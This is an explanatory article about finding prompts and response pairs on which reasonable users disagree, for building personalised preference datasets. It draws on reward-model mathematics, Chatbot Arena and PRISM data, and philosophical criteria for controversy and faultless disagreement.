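# Identifying prompts on which reasonable users disagree, for preference datasets

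## Preference data and what it can reveal about individual users

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt to a language model, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. Chatbot developers use these pairs to train their models to give responses that people like, and they usually pool everyone's choices. Researchers have also begun to use the pairs to learn what individual users like. Many pairs do not help with this, because the prompt has one correct answer or one response is plainly bad, so nearly everyone makes the same choice. Researchers who build datasets for personalisation therefore try to find prompts on which reasonable users would choose differently.

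### From a choice to a reward model

Labeling a preference pair takes little effort. A website or annotation tool shows a person two responses to the same prompt, and the person marks the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons instead of absolute scores because it is difficult to hold many different users to one grading standard, whereas each user can compare responses by their own standard. Some datasets replace the person with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to say which response is better, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes. Those labels provide no direct evidence about any individual user.

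Developers then train a reward model on the pairs. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses people will like more. Developers can use the rewards to train the chatbot (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or have the chatbot write several responses and keep the one with the highest reward.

Since people supply choices and the reward model supplies numbers, something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of responses A and B, then

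P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and logistic(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a person will choose A about 82% of the time. If the rewards were equal, the predicted probability would be 50%.

Training starts from more or less arbitrary rewards and adjusts them to fit the recorded choices. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the person chose A in the example above, the loss is 0.20; if the person chose B, it is 1.70, and the program makes a larger correction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only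 the differences matter, rewards of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

### Two groups who want opposite things

A pooled reward model gives a response the same reward for every user, which is harmless when users agree. Suppose instead that half of all users want short answers and half want thorough ones. Given a three-sentence answer (A) and a two-page answer (B) to the prompt "How does a vaccine work?", the first half choose A and the second half choose B.

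Write d for the difference r_A − r_B. The average loss over all users is

½ × [−ln logistic(d)] + ½ × [−ln logistic(−d)].

With d = 2, each user who chose A contributes a loss of 0.13 and each user who chose B contributes 2.13, for an average of 1.13. With d = −2, the two groups' losses swap and the average is the same. With d = 0, every user contributes 0.69, which is the lowest possible average. More generally, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of users who chose A, so an even split drives d to zero. The pooled model therefore predicts a 50% chance that a user will choose A, even though no user is undecided. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) give the same example with a formal and a casual response in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, and observe that the resulting model satisfies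 neither user.

A personalised reward model makes the reward depend on information about the user, most often a few of their earlier choices. For the vaccine prompt, it can set d = 2 for users who have favoured short answers and d = −2 for users who have favoured long ones, which lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.13.

One way to build such a model is reward factorisation, used by Lee and colleagues, in which all users share a few basic reward functions and each user has their own weights over them. Suppose one function scores brevity and another thoroughness, and that A scores 3 for brevity and 1 for thoroughness, while B scores 1 and 3. A user with weights of 0.9 on brevity and 0.1 on thoroughness gives A a reward of 2.8 and B a reward of 1.2, which means an 83% chance of choosing A. With the weights reversed, the chance is 17%. With equal weights, the two rewards are equal and the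 chance is 50%. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares other designs, including models that take the user's past pairs or a written summary of the user's preferences as input, and models with some parameters specific to each user.

When the groups are unequal, the pooled model favours the larger one. If 80% of users choose A, the loss is lowest at d = 1.39, and a chatbot trained to maximise reward will give everybody short answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore reduces that information, even though the majority gains only slightly and the poorer students lose a great deal, because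 every choice counts the same however much depends on it. The paper also proves that when there are many candidate responses, a pooled model trained on unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that orders responses by their average probability of beating the others.

Poddar and colleagues compared pooled and personalised models using simulated users. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each response separately on several qualities, and constructed one user who always prefers the more helpful response and another who always prefers the more honest one. They dropped the pairs on which all users agreed or were indecisive, partly because a choice that all users would make can't help identify who made it. On the remaining pairs, the pooled model predicted 49.84% of choices correctly and the personalised model 74.75%. The pooled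 result was almost inevitable because the two users disagreed on those pairs, and real users seldom differ so cleanly.

In a smaller test by the same group, two simulated users ranked four kinds of pet. They agreed on the best and the worst but disagreed about the middle two. On a dataset of only the disputed comparisons, the pooled model was right 63.27% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 94.92% when the dataset also included the agreed comparisons, but it still could not adapt to either user where they differed. The personalised model scored 100% on both versions. A dataset with many agreed comparisons can therefore make a pooled model look nearly perfect and hide the cases where personalisation matters.

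In practice, reward models trained on pooled preferences often don't show the zero score gap that theory predicts when users are evenly split. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two datasets in which several annotators had judged every pair, then tested them on 500 further examples from each. On pairs that divided the annotators, the models favoured one response about as strongly as on pairs with high agreement. This may be partly because dataset builders commonly store only the majority's verdict, which makes a three-to-two split look the same as a unanimous vote. But the pattern persisted when Zhang and colleagues trained on every annotator's label.

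### What a choice says about the chooser

If the prompt is "What is 2+2?" and the two responses are 4 and 5, a user's choice shows only whether they spotted the error. Almost everyone chooses 4, whether they like short or long answers. A user who chooses 5 has misread, clicked the wrong button or meant to cause trouble.

Suppose that a new user is equally likely to belong to the group that wants short answers or the group that wants thorough ones, and that people choose according to their group's preference 90% of the time. If the user picks the short answer about vaccines, the probability that they belong to the first group rises from 50% to 90%. For the arithmetic question, suppose that 98% of each group picks the right answer. Whichever response the user picks, the probability stays at 50%, and it would still be 50% after a thousand such choices.

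Such pairs are still useful because they teach a pooled model that correct answers beat incorrect ones, and a developer who wants to please everyone would keep them. But what a reward model can learn depends on the distinctions in its pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn only coarse preferences.

Pairs on which nearly everyone agrees are wasteful because each user supplies so little data. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) put the usual amount at 5 to 15 pairs per user in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. Even an informative pair is ambiguous, since a person who picks the shorter of two answers about vaccines may have liked its length, its tone or some fact in it. If nearly everyone would agree on half of a user's ten pairs, only five remain to tell these explanations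 apart. In a simulated control task, Poddar and colleagues' system performed as well with half as many questions when it selected the comparisons likely to reveal most about the user.

### Chatbot Arena and PRISM

Much of the work on selecting prompts draws on two collections of real choices. One is from Chatbot Arena, a public website that LMSYS, a research collaboration among several universities, opened in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two models labeled "Model A" and "Model B", and can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway the visitor. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users by January 2024, and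 *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total at over 3 million.

The site exists to rank models. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model one score, whereas a reward model scores each response. Visitors often come to test the models, and Ryan and colleagues report that the most popular subjects are software errors and questions about AI and software. The release they used has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, about two and a half per person, which is too few to learn much about most users.

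There are signs of real differences among heavier users. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compared each ranking with the one from pooled votes. The correlation averaged only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings. These figures probably overstate how much tastes vary, because one person's votes make a noisy ranking, and noise alone would pull the correlations towards zero. The gap between the two methods also suggests an overstatement.

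PRISM is a research dataset built to record differences between people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries and collected 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, values and what they want from a chatbot. Participants were then asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them or related to their values, and two on something that people in their community or country disagree about.

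Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, giving two responses at each later turn. Ratings of four answers convert easily into six preference pairs. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted participants to apply their own standards.

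The survey answers show where those standards diverge. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. On whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, the average was 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. All PRISM participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people, which limits how well it represents humanity. The models were also instructed to keep each response to 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for users to differ over length.

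In both datasets, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the responses. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) recommends this arrangement for judging personalised responses, because it found that even trained annotators agree only moderately when they rate such responses on someone else's behalf. However, since participants write their own prompts and see their own responses, each pair normally gets only one verdict. A person or program therefore has to estimate from the text how many other people would have chosen differently.

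### Sorting prompts automatically

To sort tens of thousands of conversations, researchers use a classifier, a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "personalisable" and "not personalisable". Ryan and colleagues made theirs by giving written criteria to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. Such a prompt can also include demonstrations, which are correctly labelled examples for the model to imitate. Researchers test the classifier by comparing its labels with human ones on a held-out set, which contains labelled examples not used when writing the criteria or choosing the demonstrations. Otherwise, a high score might mean only that the classifier suits the examples used to tune it. Ryan and colleagues labelled 100 Chatbot Arena examples by hand and assigned 20 to training, 30 to development (comparing versions of the classifier) and 50 to the final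 test.

A classifier still needs a criterion for which prompts to keep when the aim is to learn how users differ. Keeping a prompt like the sum uses up one of a user's few pairs on a choice that everyone makes the same way, while discarding a prompt like the one about vaccines loses evidence that no other user can supply. The most direct criterion researchers have tried is whether reasonable people could disagree about how to answer the prompt.

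## What counts as reasonable disagreement

Ryan and colleagues classify prompts by asking, "Would reasonable users potentially disagree about how this question should be answered?" If so, the prompt passes this reasonable-disagreement test and counts as personalisable. Their written criteria for GPT-4o-mini add examples. Requests for creative writing pass, as do opinion questions ("What are the best books for a software engineer?") and requests for explanations that could vary in depth or tone. Questions with a single correct answer fail, as do translations, reformatting jobs and trick questions meant to test the model. The criteria do not define "reasonable", and whether a prompt passes can depend on how strictly one reads each word of the test.

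### "Disagree", "potentially" and "reasonable"

Disagreement has to include any difference in the answers people want, not only cases where one person asserts something that another denies. Requiring a contradiction would exclude nearly all creative prompts. Ryan and colleagues, for example, count "Write a Hemingway-style description of a beach" as personalisable, yet two users who prefer different descriptions need not contradict each other.

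The test also covers disagreement about *how* a question should be answered, in manner as well as content. "Explain gravity to a 5-year-old" passes because parents who agree about gravity may still want different answers, such as a story or a demonstration with a ball. Taken far enough, the same reasoning would admit "What is 2+2?", since one user may want just the digit and another a picture of four apples. Ryan and colleagues' single-answer rule excludes that question. But they admit "Why do chatbots use the phrase 'as an AI language model'?", which also has a factual answer, on the grounds that it invites reasoning and interpretation.

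"Potentially" can mean that disagreement is likely or only that it is possible. Suppose that 95% of a website's users see nothing wrong with eating meat. The prompt "Is it wrong to eat meat?" fails the test if a substantial share of users must disagree with each other, but passes if one possible dissenter is enough. If that dissenter could be anyone, every prompt passes unless the word "reasonable" rules some dissenters out.

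"Reasonable" can describe a person or a view. A sensible, well-meaning parent may believe that vaccines cause autism because a trusted friend said so. The prompt passes if the test is about reasonable people, because this parent's dissent counts, but fails if the test is about views that hold up when checked against the evidence. The test mentions reasonable users, which favours the first reading, but the single-answer rule makes sense only on the second. Kelly (2006) makes a similar distinction, arguing that a person can dismiss dissenters who are foolish, careless or missing some evidence, but that in many disputes the dissenters have none of these faults.

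Philosophers disagree about whether careful people with the same evidence can reasonably reach opposite conclusions. Gideon Rosen thinks it obvious that they can. In a passage quoted in *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement*, he points to juries that split over a hard case and palaeontologists who dispute what killed the dinosaurs. Richard Feldman argued that once two people have shared all their evidence, they cannot both reasonably keep opposite beliefs. Hazlett argues that they can, at least in religion and politics, and that each can recognise the other as reasonable.

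Feldman's standard would require a dataset builder to discard most moral questions, because at most one side could reasonably keep its view after a full discussion. A standard based on what each user happens to know would count the mistaken parent's view as reasonable. A workable standard between these two would count a view as reasonable if a careful person who knew the publicly available evidence could hold it.

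### Actual and reasonable disagreement

Whether people do disagree and whether they could reasonably disagree are separate questions, so there are four combinations. The table covers only the content of the answer, not its length or tone.

| | Opposing answers are reasonable | One answer is an error |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree | Should euthanasia be legal? | Do vaccines cause autism? |
| People mostly agree | Is it wrong to eat meat? | Does smoking raise the risk of cancer? |

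One user may think that a dying patient in pain should be free to choose euthanasia, while another fears that elderly and disabled people would feel pressure to choose it. They could read the same reports from countries where it is legal and still disagree. They would choose different responses from the same pair, and neither choice would be a mistake.

People also disagree about whether vaccines cause autism, but large studies have found no higher rate of autism among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated ones. EdCan, a Canadian education network, puts public health among the subjects that are "publicly controversial but epistemically settled". Unlike a preference pair on the sum, a pair on this prompt would reveal something about the user, since someone who prefers the response affirming a link probably believes in one. A personalised reward model could learn this preference, and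 a chatbot trained on its rewards would tell believers that they are right. This is sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user who should be corrected. The pair should be dropped because it would teach the model to mislead people.

The question about meat has the opposite problem. Hand's *Moral education in the community of inquiry* lists "do not eat meat" among the moral standards for which the arguments on either side are inconclusive, so the prompt passes the test. But most people eat meat, so most users' answers yield little information. Information is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss reveals one bit. If users split evenly between two responses, a choice can reveal up to one bit about the chooser. If 95% pick the same response, the average falls to at most 0.29 bits. The rare dissenter's choice still reveals up to 4.3 bits, but a pooled reward model would score the majority's response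 higher every time. A builder who wants to serve minorities has a reason to keep such prompts, but needs many users to find the dissenters.

Users can reasonably disagree about how a question should be answered even when the facts are not in reasonable dispute. Hardly anyone now denies that smoking raises the risk of cancer, and those who do are wrong, so disagreement about that fact isn't useful to a dataset builder. But a smoker who is trying to quit may want encouragement, while a medical student may want figures. On the vaccine question, a worried parent may likewise prefer a gentle explanation to a list of studies.

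### Which questions schools should leave open

Philosophers of education have argued about a similar problem since the 1970s. They debate how to tell when a teacher should try to persuade the class of the right answer, which they call directive teaching, and when the teacher should explain the opposing views and let pupils make up their own minds.

Charles Bailey proposed that an issue is controversial if a number of people disagree about it, which later writers call the behavioural criterion. Anyone can apply it by counting the people who disagree. The usual objection is that it classes too many issues as controversial. Aldridge (2026), in *Reading Task*, a guide to a 2007 article by Michael Hand, gives the example of people who deny that the Earth is round. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, recalls a 2014 Californian school assignment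 that had pupils examine whether the Holocaust happened. Bailey's criterion would permit this assignment because Holocaust deniers exist.

The behavioural criterion can also leave out open questions. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) quotes Hand's observation that some open questions are too remote from people's concerns to cause much dispute. The criterion has an advantage for preference data that it lacks in schools, because it selects the prompts on which users' choices differ. But it also selects questions on which disagreement isn't reasonable, such as the one about vaccines and autism.

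The political criterion applies only to moral questions. Under it, teachers should leave open every moral question that a liberal state's public values, such as basic rights and liberties, do not settle. The reasoning is that the state should enforce only those values, and that teachers should not endorse a moral principle the state should not enforce. Hand rejects the second premise because teaching consists of giving advice and information, not commands. Aldridge gives the example of healthy eating, which schools may surely recommend even though the state should not force anyone to eat well. Anders and Shudak add that public values change. In their account, divorce went from clearly wrong to controversial to clearly acceptable as American attitudes shifted, and such shifts do not show how strong the arguments are.

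Some liberals reply that public institutions should limit themselves to what politically reasonable citizens can accept, even where the evidence supports more. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, answers that this position either has absurd consequences or avoids them only by undermining itself. Hand's objection also applies to chatbots, which likewise advise people but cannot compel them.

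Robert Dearden proposed the epistemic criterion in 1981. On this criterion, a question is controversial when people can hold opposing views on it and none of those views is "contrary to reason". Hand argued for it in his 2007 article and again in 2008, and Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, reconstructs his case, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The central aim of education is to make pupils able and inclined to think and act rationally.
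2. If a teacher stays neutral when the evidence is decisive, pupils will conclude that evidence does not settle what to believe.
3. If a teacher wins pupils over to a view that the evidence does not establish, the teacher must have used something other than evidence to persuade them.
4. Teachers should therefore endorse a view when the evidence for it is decisive, and only then.

Warnick and Smith dispute the second premise. A teacher who sets a mathematics problem and withholds the answer does not lead pupils to think there is no answer. Tillson agrees and also disputes the third premise. An argument can make a belief reasonable without making disbelief unreasonable, so a teacher could persuade pupils of a contested view by honest means.

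Tillson nevertheless keeps the epistemic criterion for propositions where being wrong does serious harm. He imagines a world where only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A smoker with lung cancer asks his doctor why nobody told him, and the doctor replies that he never asked. Tillson argues that the doctors have wronged him because people who know such a thing have a duty to spread it. This defence suits chatbots better than Hand's, because a parent who asks whether a vaccine is safe may act on the answer whether or not the chatbot's developer aims to educate.

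A more practical objection is that people disagree about which views are contrary to reason. The philosopher David Archard argued that sincere, conscientious people can disagree endlessly about whether a reason is good. Hand replied that conscientious people are not normally confused, and that they have reached agreement on important questions in most areas of life. Bertucio finds this hard to square with public arguments over abortion, euthanasia and torture, where the dispute is about how good each side's reasons are. He concludes that in moral matters the epistemic criterion collapses into the behavioural one, since the majority of educators, or the loudest, will decide what counts as reasonable. Hand still defends the epistemic criterion in *Revisited* (2026).

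Past uses of the criterion give Bertucio some support. Hand applied it to the morality of homosexual acts and found every argument against them indefensible, so he held that schools should teach the matter as settled. Anders and Shudak applied it to same-sex marriage and judged the question controversial, citing the reasoned positions in court decisions. The two questions differ, but many of the same arguments are made about both. Dearden himself foresaw that serious people might disagree about whether a question is open, and wondered whether to settle such cases by voting or by calling in experts.

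Anders and Shudak use what they call the theoretic criterion, which counts an issue as controversial if authorities in the relevant fields cannot agree. This works fairly well for medicine or palaeontology. On moral questions, the dispute becomes one about who the authorities are, and for most matters of taste there are no authorities to consult.

Dearden also took "reason" to mean the public knowledge and standards of proof developed so far, which change over time. He gave the far side of the Moon as an example. People could once reasonably disagree about its character, but on some points they no longer can. Labels on prompts can become outdated in the same way, so a builder who reuses an old dataset may need to recheck the factual questions.

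### Rawls and the burdens of judgment

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls used the term "burdens of judgment" for the reasons careful and sincere people disagree. Evidence can be complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently, and most moral and political concepts are vague in borderline cases. People's differing experiences also shape their judgments. Often there are different kinds of moral considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every value. Rawls distinguished these causes from prejudice, self-interest and wilfulness, which also produce disagreement but do not make it reasonable.

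Rawls argued that free institutions do not remove the burdens of judgment, so lasting disagreement about religion and morality is the normal result of people using their reason. He concluded that it is unreasonable to use state power to impose one's own doctrine on others. Critics object that anyone who takes the burdens seriously should also lose confidence in their own convictions. Rawls replied that people can accept the burdens as a reason not to force their convictions on others without doubting those convictions themselves.

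A labeller can use the list as a check by asking which of the burdens would explain a dispute. Several explain the dispute over euthanasia. People weigh the relief of suffering against the protection of the vulnerable, "unbearable" is a vague word, and someone who has nursed a dying parent may judge differently from someone who has not. None of the burdens explains a dispute over whether vaccines cause autism, because the large studies agree and the causal question involves no conflict of values. But people who accept all the medical evidence can still disagree about whether schools should require vaccination, because they weigh parental freedom and public health differently. A labeller that reacts only to the topic of vaccination will give both prompts the same label and get one of them wrong.

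### Faultless disagreement about taste

Rawls's list is about judgments that people are trying to get right, and taste seems different. Tillson notes that a teacher can mark "2 + 2 = 5" as wrong but not "blue is nicer than pink". The philosopher Max Kölbel gave such cases their usual name in a 2004 paper, *Faultless Disagreement*. In a faultless disagreement, one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake.

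It is not obvious that this is possible. Suppose Anna believes that liquorice is tasty and Ben believes that it is not. Four statements about them all look plausible:

1. Anna and Ben disagree, because Ben denies the very thing that Anna believes.
2. Neither has made a mistake.
3. Anna's belief is either true for everyone or false for everyone.
4. Anyone who believes something false has made a mistake.

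These statements cannot all be correct. By the third, either Anna or Ben believes something false, and by the fourth, that person has made a mistake, which contradicts the second. Kölbel rejects the third. On his view, Anna's belief is true from her perspective and false from Ben's, and people are at fault only if they believe something untrue from their own perspective. Other philosophers reject the first. They think Anna means that liquorice is tasty to her and Ben means that it is not tasty to him, so they disagree no more than they would if she were hungry and he were not.

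Isidora Stojanovic argued against Kölbel in 2007 that no disagreement is faultless. Either the two people really disagree and one of them is wrong, or both are right and they have misunderstood each other. Defenders of Kölbel's approach reply that nobody could accept both beliefs at once from a single perspective, whereas Ben can accept that Anna is hungry and he is not.

A dataset builder does not have to settle which of these accounts is right, because Anna and Ben would choose different dessert recipes on any of them, and that is enough for a preference pair. The useful part of Kölbel's definition is that neither person is mistaken, since a chatbot can then give each user the recipe they like without misleading either of them.

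The criteria lead a builder to keep different prompts, as the following table shows. It again considers only the content of answers.

| Criterion | What a builder keeps | Example kept | Example dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Prompts on which many people do disagree | Do vaccines cause autism? | Is it wrong to eat meat? |
| Political | Moral questions that public values leave open | Is it wrong to eat unhealthily? | Do people of all races deserve equal rights? |
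| Epistemic | Prompts on which opposing views are not contrary to reason | Is it wrong to eat meat? | Do vaccines cause autism? |
| Theoretic | Prompts that divide the relevant experts | What killed the dinosaurs? | Is blue nicer than pink? |
| Burdens of judgment | Prompts on which careful people differ because of the causes that Rawls lists | Should euthanasia be legal? | What is 2+2? |
| Faultless disagreement | Prompts on which neither side is mistaken | Is blue nicer than pink? | What killed the dinosaurs? |

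The epistemic criterion is closest to Ryan and colleagues' test, since both depend on what a reasonable person could think. Their test is broader because it also includes differences over style and depth that have nothing to do with evidence.

### Taste, value and unsettled fact

"Is blue nicer than pink?", "Should euthanasia be legal?" and "What killed the dinosaurs?" can all pass the reasonable-disagreement test, but for different reasons. The answer to the first depends on who is asking. People disagree on the second because they weigh real considerations differently, and on the third because the evidence is consistent with more than one account, even though only one can be right. Ryan and colleagues put all such prompts in a single class. The differences matter to a developer who goes on to train a chatbot, because passing the test does not mean that each user should get a different answer.

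The case for personalising is simple when users disagree about taste. A user who likes short, dry jokes should get short, dry jokes. The same holds for the tone, length and difficulty of an explanation, whatever its subject.

The case for giving users different answers is weak when the facts are unsettled. If a chatbot matched its answer to what each user already believed, telling some that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs and others that volcanoes did, at least one group would be misinformed. Everyone is better served by the same account of the evidence, including how strongly it favours each explanation. That account can take a side. Warnick and Smith, as quoted by Tillson, recommend "soft-directive teaching", in which the teacher states the most reasonable position, gives the reasons for it, and invites pupils to consider why it might be wrong. A chatbot could do this for every user and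 still adjust how much knowledge of palaeontology it assumes.

Questions of value are harder. Hand advises teaching pupils the arguments on each side of controversial moral standards so that they can form considered views. The whole class would get the same balanced lesson, so under the epistemic criterion, questions that pass should get balanced answers rather than personalised ones. A chatbot that argued each user's own side on legal euthanasia would make supporters and opponents more confident in their views without giving them any new reason to be.

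But people also ask chatbots for advice on their own lives, and good advice takes account of what the person cares about. A devout Catholic who asks how to think about a dying father's treatment may want help reasoning within Catholic teaching, not a survey of every ethical theory. Users themselves seem to disagree about this, since PRISM participants were widely split over whether a chatbot should reflect their values. One plausible rule is to personalise when the user asks for help applying their own values, and to give a balanced answer when they ask which values are right.

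Many prompts mix all of these. "Should I become a vegetarian?" is partly about health, where some of the evidence is settled and some is not, partly about the moral standing of animals, and partly about what the user likes to eat. A good answer would give every user the same medical facts, set out the moral arguments fairly, and suggest recipes to suit the user's tastes. If a preference dataset records only that the prompt is personalisable and that a user chose response A, a reward model trained on it may learn to favour answers that tailor the medical facts as well as the recipes.

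## Disagreement about a prompt and disagreement about its responses

Whether a choice reveals anything about the user also depends on the two responses. Suppose a user asks "Should I become a vegetarian?" and both responses make the same points in nearly the same words. People disagree about the question, but the user's choice between these responses is close to random. The choice is just as uninformative if one response is sensible and the other is gibberish, because nearly everyone would choose the sensible one.

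Ryan and colleagues therefore ask a second question: "Could two completely reasonable people disagree on which of these responses is better?" If so, the two responses are a personalisable response pair. The labeller now compares two actual responses, whereas to judge a prompt it has to imagine the answers people might want.

A third question is how common the disagreement is. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), which measures how much users actually disagree, separates inputs on which anyone disagrees from those on which at least 30% of users depart from the majority. A pair can pass Ryan and colleagues' test even if far fewer than 30% of users would depart from the majority. One Chatbot Arena user asked for films like the video game Factorio. The conversation passed the check for personalisable prompts and responses, but Ryan and colleagues later dropped it because five LLM judges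 all preferred the same response.

### When the responses are too alike

Language models often give similar answers even where people want different ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a chatbot offers two secular replies, neither group can show which kind it prefers.

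To see how common this is, they had 21 models write sets of four responses to everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security ahead of personal autonomy. Yet in their survey of 15,000 people in five countries, many participants preferred such responses. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified the responses and matched human labels only 80 to 91% of the time. They also cover just two broad dimensions of value, so the responses may have varied more in length or tone.

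Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably add variety. Mixing responses from several models would probably not add much either, since all 21 leaned the same way in English. Asking a single model for four responses at once that "represent diverse values" worked better, raising the two figures to 60% and 53%. A builder who collects new data can do this, but one who reuses old conversations has to check each pair of existing responses.

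### The written criteria

Ryan and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini separate rules for prompts and responses. Besides creative writing and opinion questions, the prompt rules allow speculative requests ("Describe a day in an alternate reality") and summaries. A summary of the Bible, for example, can emphasise theology, history or narrative. The prompt rules also allow technical instructions, such as how to shrink a model by storing its numbers less precisely, and programming tasks where the code can vary in style, documentation or organisation.

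The single-answer rule excludes even questions with long answers, such as a request for the names for the inhabitants of the 12 most populous Arabic countries. The rule against prompts that only test the model, such as "Add one line of Java code", depends on why the user wrote the prompt, which a labeller cannot see. "Write a Python program for X" passes this rule, although many Chatbot Arena visitors who ask for a whole program are also testing the model.

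The rules for response pairs turn on how the two responses differ. The table gives an illustration of each.

| Difference between the responses | Does the pair pass? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, style or depth | Yes | A playful explanation and a formal one |
| Emphasis | Yes | An account of a war's strategy and one of its cultural effects |
| Slight rewording | No | The same paragraph with a few synonyms |
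| Correctness | No | A right date and a wrong one |
| Completeness alone | No | A list of all 12 names and a list of nine |
| Language, when the user did not ask for another | No | An English answer and a Spanish one to an English question |
| One response refuses | Only if reasonable people could disagree about refusing | See below |

Completeness and depth are hard to tell apart. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al.) describes two responses that divided annotators on the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. The short answer leaves out most of the factors, but someone who wanted a quick opinion would not miss them. In contrast, a list of nine names is incomplete if the user asked for 12. A labeller can separate the two cases by asking whether the shorter response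 omits something the user requested.

In some of the worked examples, the verdict is right but the reason is poor. Under the criteria, responses to "Write a Hemingway-style description of a beach" are personalisable because they can differ in how closely they follow Hemingway's style. But the user asked for that style, so a closer imitation is better at the task. A pair of responses is more useful when both sound like Hemingway but one is bleak and the other is tender.

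### Hard cases

The criteria mark both the prompt "Explain gravity to a 5-year-old" and its responses as personalisable without showing any responses, but the verdict on the responses should depend on what they are. A story about the Earth pulling on the Moon and an experiment with a ball make a good pair, but two versions of the story that differ by a few words do not. The story also pairs badly with the false claim that air pushes things down, or with a page of equations that no five-year-old could follow. The equations differ greatly from the story in depth, but hardly anyone would choose them.

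A good prompt can have a bad pair of responses. One example in the criteria is a prompt asking for a summary of Monte Carlo methods in reinforcement learning, which train a program by having it attempt a task many times and averaging the rewards that follow each choice. People can reasonably disagree about how technical the summary should be, so the prompt passes, but the pair fails if one summary is incorrect or incoherent.

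Suppose one summary is accurate but dense, and the other is friendly but wrongly states that the program never has to wait for the end of an attempt before learning from it, which is true of a different family of methods. A beginner may choose the friendly summary without noticing the mistake, and an expert may choose the dense one only because it is right. A reward model trained on these choices could learn a preference for dense prose that the expert doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues list errors among the causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, partly because annotators overlook them, so a dataset builder who kept every pair that divided people would keep pairs like this one.

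The rule is harsh on small errors. If a long, otherwise excellent summary gets one date wrong, two people who know about the mistake could still disagree about whether the rest makes up for it. Under a more lenient rule, the test would be whether reasonable people would still disagree after someone pointed out the error.

The criteria normally reject pairs in which one model refuses and the other complies, on the grounds that the models are just behaving inconsistently, unless reasonable people would disagree about whether to refuse. Reasonable people would agree that a model should provide a cake recipe in metric units and should refuse to explain how to poison a neighbour. A model that does otherwise is malfunctioning, so the exception doesn't apply to either request.

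One of the pairs that divided annotators in *Diverging Preferences* falls between these extremes. The user asked what concepts to include in a video game about overthrowing the American government. One model declined, and the other discussed the idea enthusiastically. A person might see an ordinary request about fiction, or worry that the game is a pretext for asking about real violence. A labeller that checked only for a refusal would treat this pair the same as the cake recipe.

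Two refusals can also make a useful pair. When a user asked why Latinos are "privileged", one model replied that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologised and rejected the premise. Annotators disagreed about which was better. Someone who prefers the first may want a gentler correction or think the second is too sweeping.

The criteria exclude "What is the etymology of 'glibbermood'?" as a test of the model, since the word appears to be made up. Responses to trick questions can still be personalisable, however, if they differ significantly in tone, depth or creativity. For example, one response might be "I don't know of any such word", while another might say the same and add a playful suggestion that a glibbermood is what comes over people just before they give a speech. This pair would qualify. If the second response instead presented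 an invented Old Norse root as fact, the pair would fail because of the error.

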